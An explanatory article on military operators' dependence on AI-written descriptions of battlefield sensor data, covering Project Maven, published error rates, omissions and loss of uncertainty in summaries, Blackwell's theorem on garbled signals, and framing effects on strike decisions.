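# Operators' dependence on model-generated descriptions of the battlespace

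## How model-written reports came between sensors and operators

A model-generated description of the battlespace is an artificial intelligence (AI) model's written account of what military sensors have recorded in the area where a force is fighting. The sensors may be drone cameras, satellites, radars or radio receivers. The account is read by an operator, a person at any rank who must approve, refuse or change a military action. The underlying data are the video, imagery, radar tracks, intercepts and records on which the description is based, in the least processed form that a person can inspect.

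In a hypothetical case, a drone circles a walled compound at the edge of a town for forty minutes. Software analyses the video, combines the result with other records and shows an operator one line: "command post, no civilians observed". She can order or refuse a strike, as she could before the software existed, but she has not watched the video, and that line is all she knows about the compound.

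Software in this position is a decision-support system, which informs or advises a person who keeps the formal power to decide. In *Beyond Targeting*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) find no single clean definition in the literature and describe such systems by six functions. The systems take in data of every kind, generate insights for individual users, let those users build their own reports and displays, automate some of the steps that carry out a decision, share one body of knowledge across a force, and connect directly to existing systems. These functions go beyond support in the everyday sense, because generating insights involves selecting what the user will look at, and automating execution shortens the time between approval and its consequences.

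Critics and defenders of these systems both appeal to meaningful human control, the demand that people understand and influence a use of force enough for it to count as their decision. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without anyone's approval. Decision-support systems seem to meet the demand by design, since a person always approves. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, and that AI tools can turn processes that take hours or days into ones that take seconds. Both statements can be true even if the person knows little when making the decision.

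### Too much video and too few analysts

During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, American drones recorded more video than trained analysts could watch, and some of it was never reviewed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a paper from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes this as the problem the software was meant to solve. Precise military figures are not public, so the paper cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. At that rate, Maxar would need about 31,000 analysts to keep up with its own satellites, and the Pentagon collects far more than Maxar does.

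Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded the Pentagon's main AI project, said in a March 2026 interview that his analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. Some of the data arrived as printouts from terminals in different places. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says the new software has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. The glut extends to radio traffic as well as images. Jonathan Atwood, a former infantry platoon leader who now runs a technology company, recalls in Shephard Media's *Advances in AI sensing technology reshape how UAV operators interpret battlefield data* that several voices reporting on one radio quickly became confusing.

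Most of these people built or sell a remedy, so their exact ratios deserve some caution. The shortage is still a serious argument for machine descriptions. If nobody was ever going to watch a tape, a model's one-line account of it is the only account anyone would have. The argument is much weaker for a building that somebody proposes to bomb, because the video of one compound may run forty minutes rather than 85 years, and a person can watch all of it.

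### From a dot on the video to a package of data

Project Maven, which Cukor founded, began with a model that marked objects in video. To win support for the project, a colleague of Cukor's paid a San Francisco start-up $120,000 to train the model on unclassified drone video. The model put a white dot on the screen whenever a specific object appeared. This rudimentary demonstration impressed Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project in April 2017, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*.

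In the first deployment, in Somalia later that year, special operators judged the software useless and disconnected it. Their opinion of it improved slowly. During one live raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had noticed, although more than half of the detections at that stage were wrong. In these early years, most users had the detections drawn over the drone footage on their existing screens, so anyone watching could see when a detection was false.

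Google, an early partner in Maven, dropped out after its employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir built the prototype that became Maven's own platform, the Maven Smart System, which shows many kinds of intelligence on a single map-based screen. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the corps used it to pass "points of interest" to Ukrainian forces. Kraus describes these as packages that often held an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. For the recipients, they were already closer to written reports than to pictures. The corps sent 70 of them on some days and 267 on its record day.

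Use of Maven has grown quickly since then. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, told a conference in September 2026 that the system had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by then (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). A licence dated 1 October 2026 opened it to every command in the US Marine Corps. According to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, the Marines have also replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, so the software now carries routine reporting as well as targets. NATO bought a version in 2025 and declared it fully operational in June 2026, but Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces (TVN24, *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*).

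### The path from sensor to sentence

Public accounts of Maven describe its functions one at a time. The path below puts them in order and applies them to the invented compound.

| Step | What the step produces | What a person has in view |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Forty minutes of drone video; separately, an intercepted radio call | The moving image, if anyone is watching |
| Detection model | Boxes with labels such as "vehicle" or "antenna", each with a time and place | The image, with boxes drawn on it |
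| Fusion | One entry on a map, joined to the intercept and to older reports | A symbol; the image is still there to open |
| Language model | "Command post, no civilians observed" | A sentence |
| Brief | The same sentence among others on one page | A sentence, perhaps without any link to the video |
| Approval | An order to a weapon | The sentence and the choice to accept or refuse |

The detection model is a computer-vision model trained to recognise particular types of object. In Maven, the objects it detects appear inside yellow boxes on live satellite or drone video. CSIS writes that human analysts remain responsible for reviewing the model's labels and that the screen makes this review quick. An analyst who does the review properly still compares each label with the image, and she is the last person on the path from sensor to operator who is certain to have both.

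Fusion means joining records from different sources that concern the same place or thing. Manson reported that in 2024 Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since risen significantly. Officials say the system helps process about 6 million pages of text a day. Fusion is the step where the compound gets the label "command post". Cameras can't show command directly, so the label is an inference from an antenna, some parked vehicles and a radio call, each of which might have another explanation. The other half of the line, "No civilians observed", has even less evidence behind it and may rest only on the absence of boxes labeled "person".

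Either of two kinds of model can then write the sentence. A text-only language model works from the labels, times and places recorded in the earlier steps. It has no access to the image, so any detail it adds beyond those records is a guess. A vision-language model takes the images or video as input and produces text. Because recognition and wording happen inside one model, there may be no intermediate list of bounding boxes for anyone to check.

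Most public information about Maven suggests that its language models work from text rather than images. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets imagery for the US government, told Manson that language models can take in thousands of detections from computer-vision models and identify patterns in them over time. Palantir described a similar arrangement in March 2026, in which detections from drone sensors went to an AI agent that produced insights and recommendations. Other accounts suggest that a model may work on the images themselves. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told* reports that people familiar with the system told the BBC that analysts organise satellite imagery and drone footage in Maven, and that "the data" then go to language models for tasks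 such as identifying potential targets. "The data" could mean either text or images. In some of Palantir's demonstrations, analysts ask the software to interpret satellite images. None of these accounts describes a vision-language model that narrates live drone video to an operator in combat, and it would be wrong to assume that one is in service.

Once an operator approves a strike, the order can reach the weapon very quickly. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, compares the available aircraft or guns by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike and watches the result, all on one system. *Special Report*, which Rozouvan wrote for the defence publisher Janes after conversations with Palantir staff in May 2026, describes a set-up in which a human approves a target and the software connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground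 gave the approval through a phone or tablet link. In another example from the company, the software sends a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer and the pilot only has to release the missile. The pilot is also an operator, and is further from the imagery than anyone else in the process.

### Demonstrations and confirmed use

The best-known depiction of a commander's staff using a chatbot comes from Palantir's demonstrations of its Artificial Intelligence Platform, the layer through which Maven uses language models. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests*, which follows reporting by Wired, describes one of them. An analyst receives an alert about unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery. The analyst asks the chatbot what unit it might be, and the chatbot answers, based on patterns in the equipment, that it could be an armoured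 battalion. The analyst can send a reconnaissance drone for more images and can also ask for courses of action. The chatbot suggests several, including an airstrike, long-range artillery and a ground team, which go to a commander for approval. Once somebody has chosen a plan, the software works out routes for the troops and assigns equipment to jam enemy communications.

Two details in this sequence are relevant to the compound. The chatbot's answer is tentative and the analyst can get a second look, as a careful designer would want. However, the commander becomes involved only once there are options to choose from, and every option treats the battalion as a fact. The doubt in "could be" has to reach the commander, and NDTV does not describe how it would.

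CSIS describes a 2023 Palantir video demonstration of this type as notional, meaning that it illustrated capabilities the company was still planning. Palantir's unpublished documentation, which CSIS reviewed, is better evidence that such tools exist, though it does not establish how staffs use them in a war. The documentation describes Maven Threads, which analyses documents that a user uploads; Maven Agent Studio, which supplies interactive assistants; and Maven Logic, which lets users build functions on top of language models without writing code.

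In March 2026 Stanley described products from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, as in current use in US operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban*, citing CBS News, reports that Pentagon officials said Claude had turned dense reports and documents into summaries that analysts could review more quickly, and had supported planning and coordination. There is thus firm evidence that language models have summarised written intelligence during a war. The claim that they also helped to identify targets rests on the BBC's unnamed sources. The conversation about the armoured battalion was only a demonstration, and the claim that officials often used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors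 comes from a single person, to whom Palantir had shown a demonstration.

When a model helps write a brief, a person still compiles it. According to press reports in 2025, the NGA was also issuing intelligence products that no person helped to make. If those reports are right, the reader of such a product may be the first person to consider its subject, and may have only the text to go on. CSIS, by contrast, describes people reviewing machine labels before they are used, though it may be describing different products. The press reports alone are weak evidence for estimating how common fully automatic products have become.

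### Which language models write the reports now

Until 2026 the model used was Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would offer them there. Anthropic's relationship with the Defense Department broke down when the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, defense secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to phase out its use of Anthropic.

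Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on CBS in October 2026 that the Pentagon now relies on models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, and on open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron (Clubic, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*). Institutions can run open-weight models themselves because the parameters are public. According to Sankar, replacing Anthropic's models had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*).

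It is less clear when the change happened. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that about 90 percent of the department's classified systems had followed (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the BBC's sources said that Claude had still been in wide use the week before, including in operations against Iran, and described it as embedded in Maven. The Pentagon replied that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. Some of the late use may have been on the 10 percent of systems that Michael had still to move, but that hardly explains why the sources described the use as wide.

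After the replacement, a different model writes the sentences on the operator's screen, which otherwise looks the same. Michael reported that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok, xAI's model, far faster than both. Speed and popularity don't show whether the new models would describe the compound as the old one did, and Michael gave no comparison of their descriptions.

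### A thousand targets a day, then five thousand

The most quoted figure for what language models add comes from Manson, who said in an interview with GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models and 5,000 with them. In her book, an anonymous NGA official likewise says that language models increase targeting speed fivefold, on top of the tenfold increase from computer vision. No public test supports the fivefold increase, and "process" has no public definition.

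Officials' figures for actual strikes are lower. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran and more than 2,000 in the first 96. Stanley's total of 13,000 in 38 days averages about 340 a day. If 5,000 is roughly right, it measures how many candidate targets the system can present to people.

Staff numbers, meanwhile, have fallen. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco repeat the comparison that made Maven well known, in which 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS traces the comparison to exercises, where staff are not under fire and targeting mistakes do no harm. Sankar says planning 1,000 strikes in a day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Assuming ordinary working weeks, that is a drop from roughly four hours of labour per strike to about fourteen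 seconds. Sankar sells the system and may be exaggerating. He also insists that targeting is a multi-stage process, not a choice left to a machine, and he rejects a Bloomberg report that Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI before the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Even so, fourteen seconds is enough time to read "command post, no civilians observed" but far too little to examine the compound.

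Manson describes an army artillery targeter working at roughly this pace. He was sceptical of the system at first but came round to it, and found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared on his screen, with little information about why the software had flagged them.

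## What a description leaves out or gets wrong

Suppose the forty minutes of video behind "command post, no civilians observed" show three vans in a yard and a main building with a dish on its roof. At minute twelve, a woman and two children come through a rear gate, cross the yard in four seconds and disappear under an awning. Trees hide the eastern third of the yard throughout. A model that reduces this video to one line can invent details, misclassify or omit what the video shows, or fail to convey uncertainty.

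Invention means describing something that is not in the underlying data. If the line also mentioned "two armed guards at the gate" and no frame showed anyone there, the guards would be an invention. Researchers usually call this hallucination, though many use the word for any statement the data do not support.

A misclassification gives the wrong name or property to something that is in the data. If the dish supplies a clinic with internet access, for example, "command post" is the wrong name for a real building. *RSHallu* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) sorts errors about overhead images by whether they concern an object's existence, its attributes, its relation to other objects or the image as a whole. In one whole-image example, a model described a railway station as a large industrial complex. In another, a model mistook a greyscale image for a colour one and then reported ten buildings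 in a corner that held farmland. "Command post" is also a judgement about the whole image, so a model can label the vans and the dish correctly and still get the compound wrong.

An omission is something relevant that is in the underlying data and missing from the description, like the woman and the two children.

Loss of uncertainty happens when doubt at an earlier step doesn't reach the text. The detection model may have given the dish a score of only 55 percent as a military antenna, and the software that joined the records may have ranked "command post" just above "clinic". The line includes neither fact, and it doesn't mention the trees that hid a third of the yard. This is strictly a kind of omission, but it needs its own name because the claim missing its qualification is on the screen, so an operator can ask how sure anyone was of it. The line doesn't mention the woman and the children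 at all, so it gives her no reason to ask about them.

### Why the text cannot reveal an omission

Every claim in a description gives an operator a place to start checking, whether it turns out to be an invention or a misclassification. If she doubts that there are guards at the gate, she can open the video, find the gate and see whether anyone is standing there. When a description omits something, she has nowhere to start, because missing information "leaves no output span to inspect" (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). A summary can lack the quantity or condition on which its meaning depends even when the source supports every word of it.

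*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical summaries, explains why checking a summary for omissions takes so much more work than checking it for inventions. A reader looking for inventions has a fixed set of claims to verify. Finding omissions takes most of the work the summary was meant to save, because the reader has to go back through the whole source, decide what matters in it, and then see whether the summary includes it.

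Checking the line "No civilians observed" takes as much viewing as checking a line that doesn't mention civilians. It makes a claim about civilians that the video contradicts, but it gives no time or place, so someone must watch all forty minutes to confirm it. The wording also doesn't show whether any step on the path from the sensor searched for people.

A model reviewing a list can be much better at catching wrong entries than at noticing missing ones. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested this by giving a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, draft answer keys for vocabulary tasks and telling it to name any entries to remove or add. Of these keys, 240 were correct, 240 had two plausible wrong entries added, and 240 lacked two right ones. The model caught 71 percent of the wrong entries and recovered 10 percent of the missing ones. It also proposed about two removals for every key that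 was already correct, so part of the 71 percent probably reflects a general tendency to remove entries. A model with ten times as many parameters narrowed the gap only by proposing many unsupported additions.

The paper describes this as the weakest form of review, since a single model worked without outside information. A stronger reviewer that could see the full pool of candidate entries changed the ratio, but omissions were still harder to catch after adjusting for false alarms. Vocabulary lists are very different from drone video, and a human reviewer might do better than a small model. But she would face the same difficulty, because she can judge a wrong entry by reading it but has to supply a missing one herself.

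### One thousand sites

Suppose a staff runs 1,000 sites through the software, and 100 of them hold civilians. The model's descriptions mention civilians at 70 of those 100 sites and, for simplicity, at none of the other 900. That leaves 930 sites whose descriptions don't mention civilians, and 30 of them, or 3.2 percent, hold civilians.

The descriptions are useful because when one doesn't mention civilians, the chance that they are at the site falls from 10 percent to about 3 percent. But civilians are still present at 30 of the 930 sites without a mention, and the operator cannot tell from the text which 30. If the staff approved strikes on all 930, they would strike civilians at those 30 sites however carefully the operators had read the descriptions, because only the video shows how those sites differ from the other 900.

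To calculate the 3.2 percent, she also needs to know how often the model misses people. Suppose that in haze the model reports civilians at only 30 of the 100 sites where they are present. Civilians are then present at 70 of the 970 sites where it reports none, or 7.2 percent, but the wording on her screen is the same as on a clear day.

### Inferences travel and the evidence stays behind

Descriptions had this weakness long before software wrote them. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon called it uncertainty absorption, which happens when people draw inferences from a body of evidence and then pass on the inferences instead of the evidence. The recipient can check whether an inference is consistent with itself and with other messages, but she can't examine the evidence behind it, so she has to accept or reject it largely on her confidence in whoever drew it.

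March and Simon were describing ordinary organisational life, and an army could not function if every private forwarded everything he saw. But the chance of error grows when several inferences build on one another. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the labels "antenna" and "military vehicles" each have an 80 percent chance of being right, as does the step from those labels to "command post". If the errors are independent and any one of them makes the conclusion wrong, "command post" is right about 51 percent of the time. The operator would see the same line on the screen if it were right 99 percent of the time.

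Sending the model's confidence score along with the claim may not help, because the score itself can be wrong. According to Military Times, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, disclosed in 2021 that an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90 percent. "It was confidently wrong," he said, and he blamed the training data. An operator who saw that score would have been worse off than one who saw no score. The uncertainty was already missing from the detection model's output before anyone wrote a sentence about it. Recovering it requires measuring how often the model is right in conditions like those at the compound.

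Human staffs also leave out uncertainty when they pass on their conclusions, but an operator can phone an analyst and ask what she saw. A language model will answer if the operator asks how sure it is of the label "command post", but its answer won't be based on the detection scores and the rival labels unless earlier steps passed them to the model.

### What Blackwell proved about second-hand signals

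The statistician David Blackwell gave this kind of loss an exact form in papers of 1951 and 1953. Let θ stand for the true state of the world, for example "civilians present" or "no civilians". The underlying data x occur with probability P(x | θ), which depends on the state. Software then turns the data into a description y according to some rule Q(y | x), the probability of each description given the data. The rule may be fixed, or it may involve chance, as when a language model picks among possible next words. The important condition is that Q depends only on the data and has no separate access to θ. The description then occurs with probability

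P(y | θ) = Σₓ Q(y | x) · P(x | θ)

and y is called a garbling of x. The word covers all four faults. A rule that drops faint figures, invents guards, renames clinics or deletes "possibly" is still a rule from data to text.

Blackwell's theorem connects garbling with the expected results of decisions. A Bayesian decision-maker updates probabilities correctly on each signal and then picks the action with the best expected result. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* defines one signal as at least as informative as another if every such decision-maker can expect to do at least as well with it. Let V(x) be the expected result of the decision-maker's best decisions with the data, and V(y) the expected result with only the description. Blackwell proved that y is a garbling of x if and only if V(x) ≥ V(y) for every starting belief, every set of available actions and every way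 of valuing the outcomes.

One direction of the proof takes one step. Someone who holds the data can produce the description from it by the same rule, ignore everything else and act as the reader of the description would, so she can't do worse than the reader. It is harder to prove the converse, that if one signal is at least as good as another for every possible decision, the other must be a garbling of it.

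To see where the gain comes from, suppose the video at each of the 1,000 sites falls into one of three classes, and the model writes "no civilians observed" for two of the classes.

| What the video shows | Sites with civilians | Sites without | Share with civilians | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly visible civilians | 70 | 0 | 100% | "civilians present" |
| Brief or unclear movement | 20 | 90 | 18.2% | "no civilians observed" |
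| No movement | 10 | 810 | 1.2% | "no civilians observed" |

An operator who refuses any strike with more than a 5 percent chance of civilians would approve all 930 sites from the text alone, because each would appear to have a 3.2 percent chance. With the video, she would refuse the 110 sites with unclear movement and approve the other 820. The number of approved sites with civilians would fall from 30 to 10, but 90 of the sites she refused would have had no civilians.

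The data can also permit strikes that the text rules out. A stricter operator, whose limit is 2 percent, has to refuse all 930 sites on the text alone but can approve 820 with the video. An operator whose limit is 20 percent would approve all 930 with or without the video, which is why the theorem guarantees only that the data are at least as good as the text.

The comparison holds for all the underlying data taken together. The line about the compound draws on an intercepted call and older reports as well as the video, so it is not a garbling of the video alone. An operator who watched only the video might therefore make a worse decision than one who read only the line.

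Access to the underlying data also can't supply information the data never contained. According to Military Times, CNN's sources on the preliminary findings about the Minab school strike said that US Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence that did not show the school. Even a faithful description of that intelligence would have omitted the school.

### The cost of using the data

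Blackwell's decision-maker takes in every frame at once, without time or effort, and knows how to weigh it. A real operator would need 620 hours to watch forty minutes of video for each of the 930 sites, and a target may move or fire in the meantime. She may also lack the training to tell a clinic's dish from a command antenna. These limits matter more as operations speed up. Manson told GZERO Media that the process behind commanders' decisions now moves so fast that the ability to verify it is quietly eroding.

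This is the serious case for summaries, and the theorem does not contradict it. A person who watches a video comes away with an impression, which is itself a garbling of the video. In the Maven raid described earlier, human screeners missed a man in the bushes whom an algorithm found. An operator often has to choose between two lossy versions of the same data, one in her memory and one on her screen. Blackwell's ordering ranks them only when one is a garbling of the other. Otherwise, which is better depends on the decision she has to make.

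A description can also be far shorter than the data without losing anything relevant to the decision. If the model wrote "possible movement, unclear" for the middle row of the table, the text would separate the same three classes as the video, and all the operators in the example would decide as well from the text as from the video. Watching only the doubtful sites would take 73 hours instead of 620. But somebody has to know in advance which distinctions will matter. Unclear movement matters a lot for a strike and perhaps very little for a census of vehicles, and the same sentence may be used for both.

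The theorem also assumes a Bayesian reader who knows the rule Q, including how often the model misses people, and discounts the description accordingly. Real operators seldom satisfy this assumption. An operator who has never seen a miss rate may take "no civilians observed" to mean that the chance of civilians is close to zero. She then loses more than the gap between V(x) and V(y), because she also fails to make the best use of the description.

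So the case for relying on descriptions depends heavily on numbers: how often they are wrong, in what way, and under what conditions.

### Error rates for overhead images

Published error rates for general-purpose vision-language models are high. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 371 questions about aerial and satellite images, drawn from four existing collections. Each model wrote out its reasoning and then its answer. Three other models judged the answers, and an answer counted as faulty if a majority of the judges found any statement in it that the image did not support. GPT-4o had the lowest rate of faulty answers, at 47 percent. The rate was 49 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 56 percent for Claude 3.7 and 61 percent for Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model.

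Unsupported claims about objects were the most common fault overall. Depending on the model, 26 to 44 percent of answers named an object or category that the image did not support, and 21 to 34 percent gave an unsupported attribute such as a colour. The judges also found that 9 to 18 percent of answers gave a scene more meaning than the image supported. This is probably the closest published figure for the jump from seeing a dish and some vans to reporting a "command post".

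Liu and colleagues trace the errors to two causes. Sometimes the model fails to find the small part of a very large image that the question concerns. At other times it finds the right part, but the object is too small or indistinct to recognise. In both cases the model may answer with whatever usually appears in text about such scenes. The researchers tried making the model locate the relevant area and zoom in twice. This cut one model's rate of faulty answers from 50 to 39 percent, so most of the errors remained.

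The ten models in the main comparison did even worse at counting, answering between 8 and 19 percent of counting questions correctly on one set of real-world images. CSIS writes that software in Maven can largely automate the counting of vehicles or people in an image. Both can be true, because Maven's detection models are specially trained for the task and the boxes they draw are easy to add up. A count such as "three vans" therefore deserves much more trust if it comes from a detection model than if it comes from a general-purpose model's description of the image.

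Several features of this test make 47 to 61 percent a poor estimate for a one-line military report. The models wrote several sentences of reasoning, and one unsupported statement was enough to fail the whole answer. The judges were also models, and when two of them agreed, the third agreed with them 79 to 93 percent of the time. Most of the tested models date from 2024 and 2025, and their successors may well do better. But the test is too lenient about omissions, which it ignores. A model that left every person out of its answer would still pass if the rest was correct.

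Tests that score only the final answer can also miss faults. In one example from *Hallucination-aware Faithful Reasoning in Remote Sensing* (2026), all three versions of a model picked the correct location in an image, but some of their explanations added interpretations that nobody could verify from the image. A commander needs the correct location, but also needs to know whether the explanation correctly identifies the building there.

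The wording of a question can also lead the model into error. Zhou and colleagues included questions about things that were not in the image, such as the position of a ship where there was no ship, because biases in training incline these models towards positive answers. A hurried officer who types "where are the air defences at this compound?" likewise assumes that there are some, and the model may invent a launcher in reply.

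All of these tests use still images. With video, a model can also miss things because it processes only some of the frames. A model that takes in one frame every ten seconds would process 240 frames of the compound. The woman and the children cross the yard in four seconds, so there is a 60 percent chance that none of those frames contains them. The model would then have no image of them to describe, and tests on still images don't measure this kind of omission.

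### Maven's own figures

The only widely reported accuracy figures for Maven are old. According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Military Times repeats, the system correctly identified roughly 60 percent of objects, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, the system's rate fell below 30 percent. These figures concern detection models and predate much of the present software, so they are no guide to today's performance. They also don't separate mislabelled objects from missed ones. An operator would want to know whether the system labelled a van as a tank or didn't label it at all.

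Models are more likely to miss camouflaged objects. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are all camouflaged. Partly for that reason, he keeps a human operator in charge of every strike. He thinks automatic targeting works well in large offensives against uncamouflaged targets. His estimate is informal, but he sells such systems and would have reason to give a higher number.

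Officials now claim better results without publishing them. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving Maven's models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance" among the objectives with which Maven has helped military commands, but gives no figures. The agency has since adopted formal evaluation criteria and a standard model card, which records how a model was tested and what it is for. MeriTalk reports that NGA has accredited two models, one of them within Maven. The agency therefore presumably has error rates, but outsiders can't judge them, and it is unclear how many of the 100,000 users can.

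Without such figures, the public evidence does not support CSIS's claim that Maven can speed up targeting with no sacrifice of rigour or quality of judgement. The claim depends on analysts reviewing the machine's labels, which works best for catching false labels. An analyst will find an object the machine missed only if she searches the unlabelled parts of the image. Manson is more cautious about the language models since added to Maven. People told her that engineers can control the models' errors fairly well, but she told NPR (2026) that this claim needs continual testing.

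### What summaries of documents leave out

Language models in Maven have mostly worked on text, so studies of document summaries may resemble confirmed military use more closely than studies of images do. Some of the best measurements of what summaries leave out or get wrong come from medicine, because clinicians can compare a summary with the patient's full record.

Lin and colleagues cite two evaluations in which omissions were more common than hallucinations. In one, from 2026, clinicians reviewed 147 model-written chart summaries and flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. In the other, from 2025, 47 percent of GPT-4's summaries of emergency department visits contained omissions and 42 percent contained hallucinations. Comparing the two can't show whether newer models hallucinate less, because the studies used different systems and records, and the first counted individual faults while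 the second counted summaries that contained them.

The same researchers then looked for omissions systematically. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays and used two automatic methods, including their own, to list the ten most likely omissions from each summary. Two board-certified clinicians reviewed the lists without knowing which method had produced them. The researchers' method found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one clinician confirmed as meaningful. The rival method, which used another language model to identify what was important, found an average of 3.3. Both methods searched the same summaries, so the number of omissions found depended on the quality of the search, and a low count may only mean a weak search. The true totals could be higher, because the clinicians saw at most ten candidates from each method.

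Even a good summary leaves out most of its source. Lin and colleagues also compared 2.9 million sentences from hospital notes with the summaries that clinicians had written themselves. Only 5.9 percent of the sentences had content that was stated directly in the clinician's summary, and 63.5 percent had no bearing on it. A missing fact counts as an omission only if it matters to the reader's purpose, and experts differ about that. When two clinicians judged whether the content of 300 sentences was in a summary, their agreement was 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The model that had labelled the full set agreed with each of them at 0.41 to 0.45. These raters had the finished summary in front of them, which made their task easier than deciding in advance what a commander will need.

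An omission can also leave the text looking complete. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), experts reviewed a model's answers to questions about research papers. Some major omissions left an answer plausible but unusable in practice. One answer discussed computational efficiency at length but missed the paper's central point, that the number of data combinations grows exponentially. The experts also recorded missing references, incomplete definitions and timelines that lacked required events. An account of the compound that left out minute twelve would be an error of the last kind.

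When a model omits qualifications, it turns a limited finding into a general one. For example, it might shorten "No people visible in the western part of the yard between 10:00 and 10:40" to "no civilians observed", dropping the place and the times. A reviewer who checks the shorter claim against the video of the western yard will pass it, because each remaining word has support in the source, even though the claim also covers ground that no camera recorded.

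The study closest to military reporting is an older one, *SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023). Its system writes situation reports for intelligence analysts from news articles and links its claims to the sources. An expert analyst edited the reports until they were acceptable, removing under 2.5 percent of the generated text. The researchers took this as a sign that the drafts were a valuable foundation. The analyst spent most of the editing effort adding evidence.

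The analyst evidently found little to delete, which suggests that the system invented little, although it worked from published news and one analyst's standard of acceptability is thin evidence. The deletion rate doesn't measure what the drafts omitted. The analyst's additions are better evidence of that, and he or she could make them because the links led back to the articles and there was time, and the expertise, to notice what was missing. An operator with fourteen seconds for each strike has no time to add anything, and in many cases the draft no longer has its sources attached.

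## How wording steers the judgment

A description can be free of inventions, misclassifications and omissions and still lead an operator to the wrong decision. Suppose that late in the video of the compound, six men share a meal in the yard. One model describes them as "six military-age males gathering" and another as "six men eating in a courtyard". Both descriptions are accurate, but an operator who reads the first is probably more likely to approve a strike. The descriptions differ in framing, the choice of words, order and emphasis that can lead to different judgments of the same facts.

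"Military-age" classifies the men by whether they could fight, so the operator begins with the possibility that they do. "Gathering" gives no reason why they are together, and after "military-age males" it suggests a meeting of fighters. "Eating" gives an ordinary reason, and "courtyard" suggests a home. The gentler description isn't always the better one. If the six were fighters having a meal before attacking a patrol, "six men eating in a courtyard" would be the misleading description.

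The two reports also differ slightly in content, because "gathering" could describe a prayer or a briefing as well as a meal. Two descriptions can also give the same facts in a different order. "Possible rifle next to one of six men eating" starts with the weapon, while "six men eating, one with a possible rifle next to him" starts with the meal. A reader could reconstruct either sentence from the other, so they are equally informative in Blackwell's terms. A Bayesian decision-maker who knew that the order meant nothing would make the same decision after reading either.

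### Lives saved and lives lost

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people often choose differently when the same options are worded differently. They told students that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain programme. A second group of 155 had the same choice described in terms of deaths. Under one programme, 400 people would die for certain. Under the other, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent chose the certain programme.

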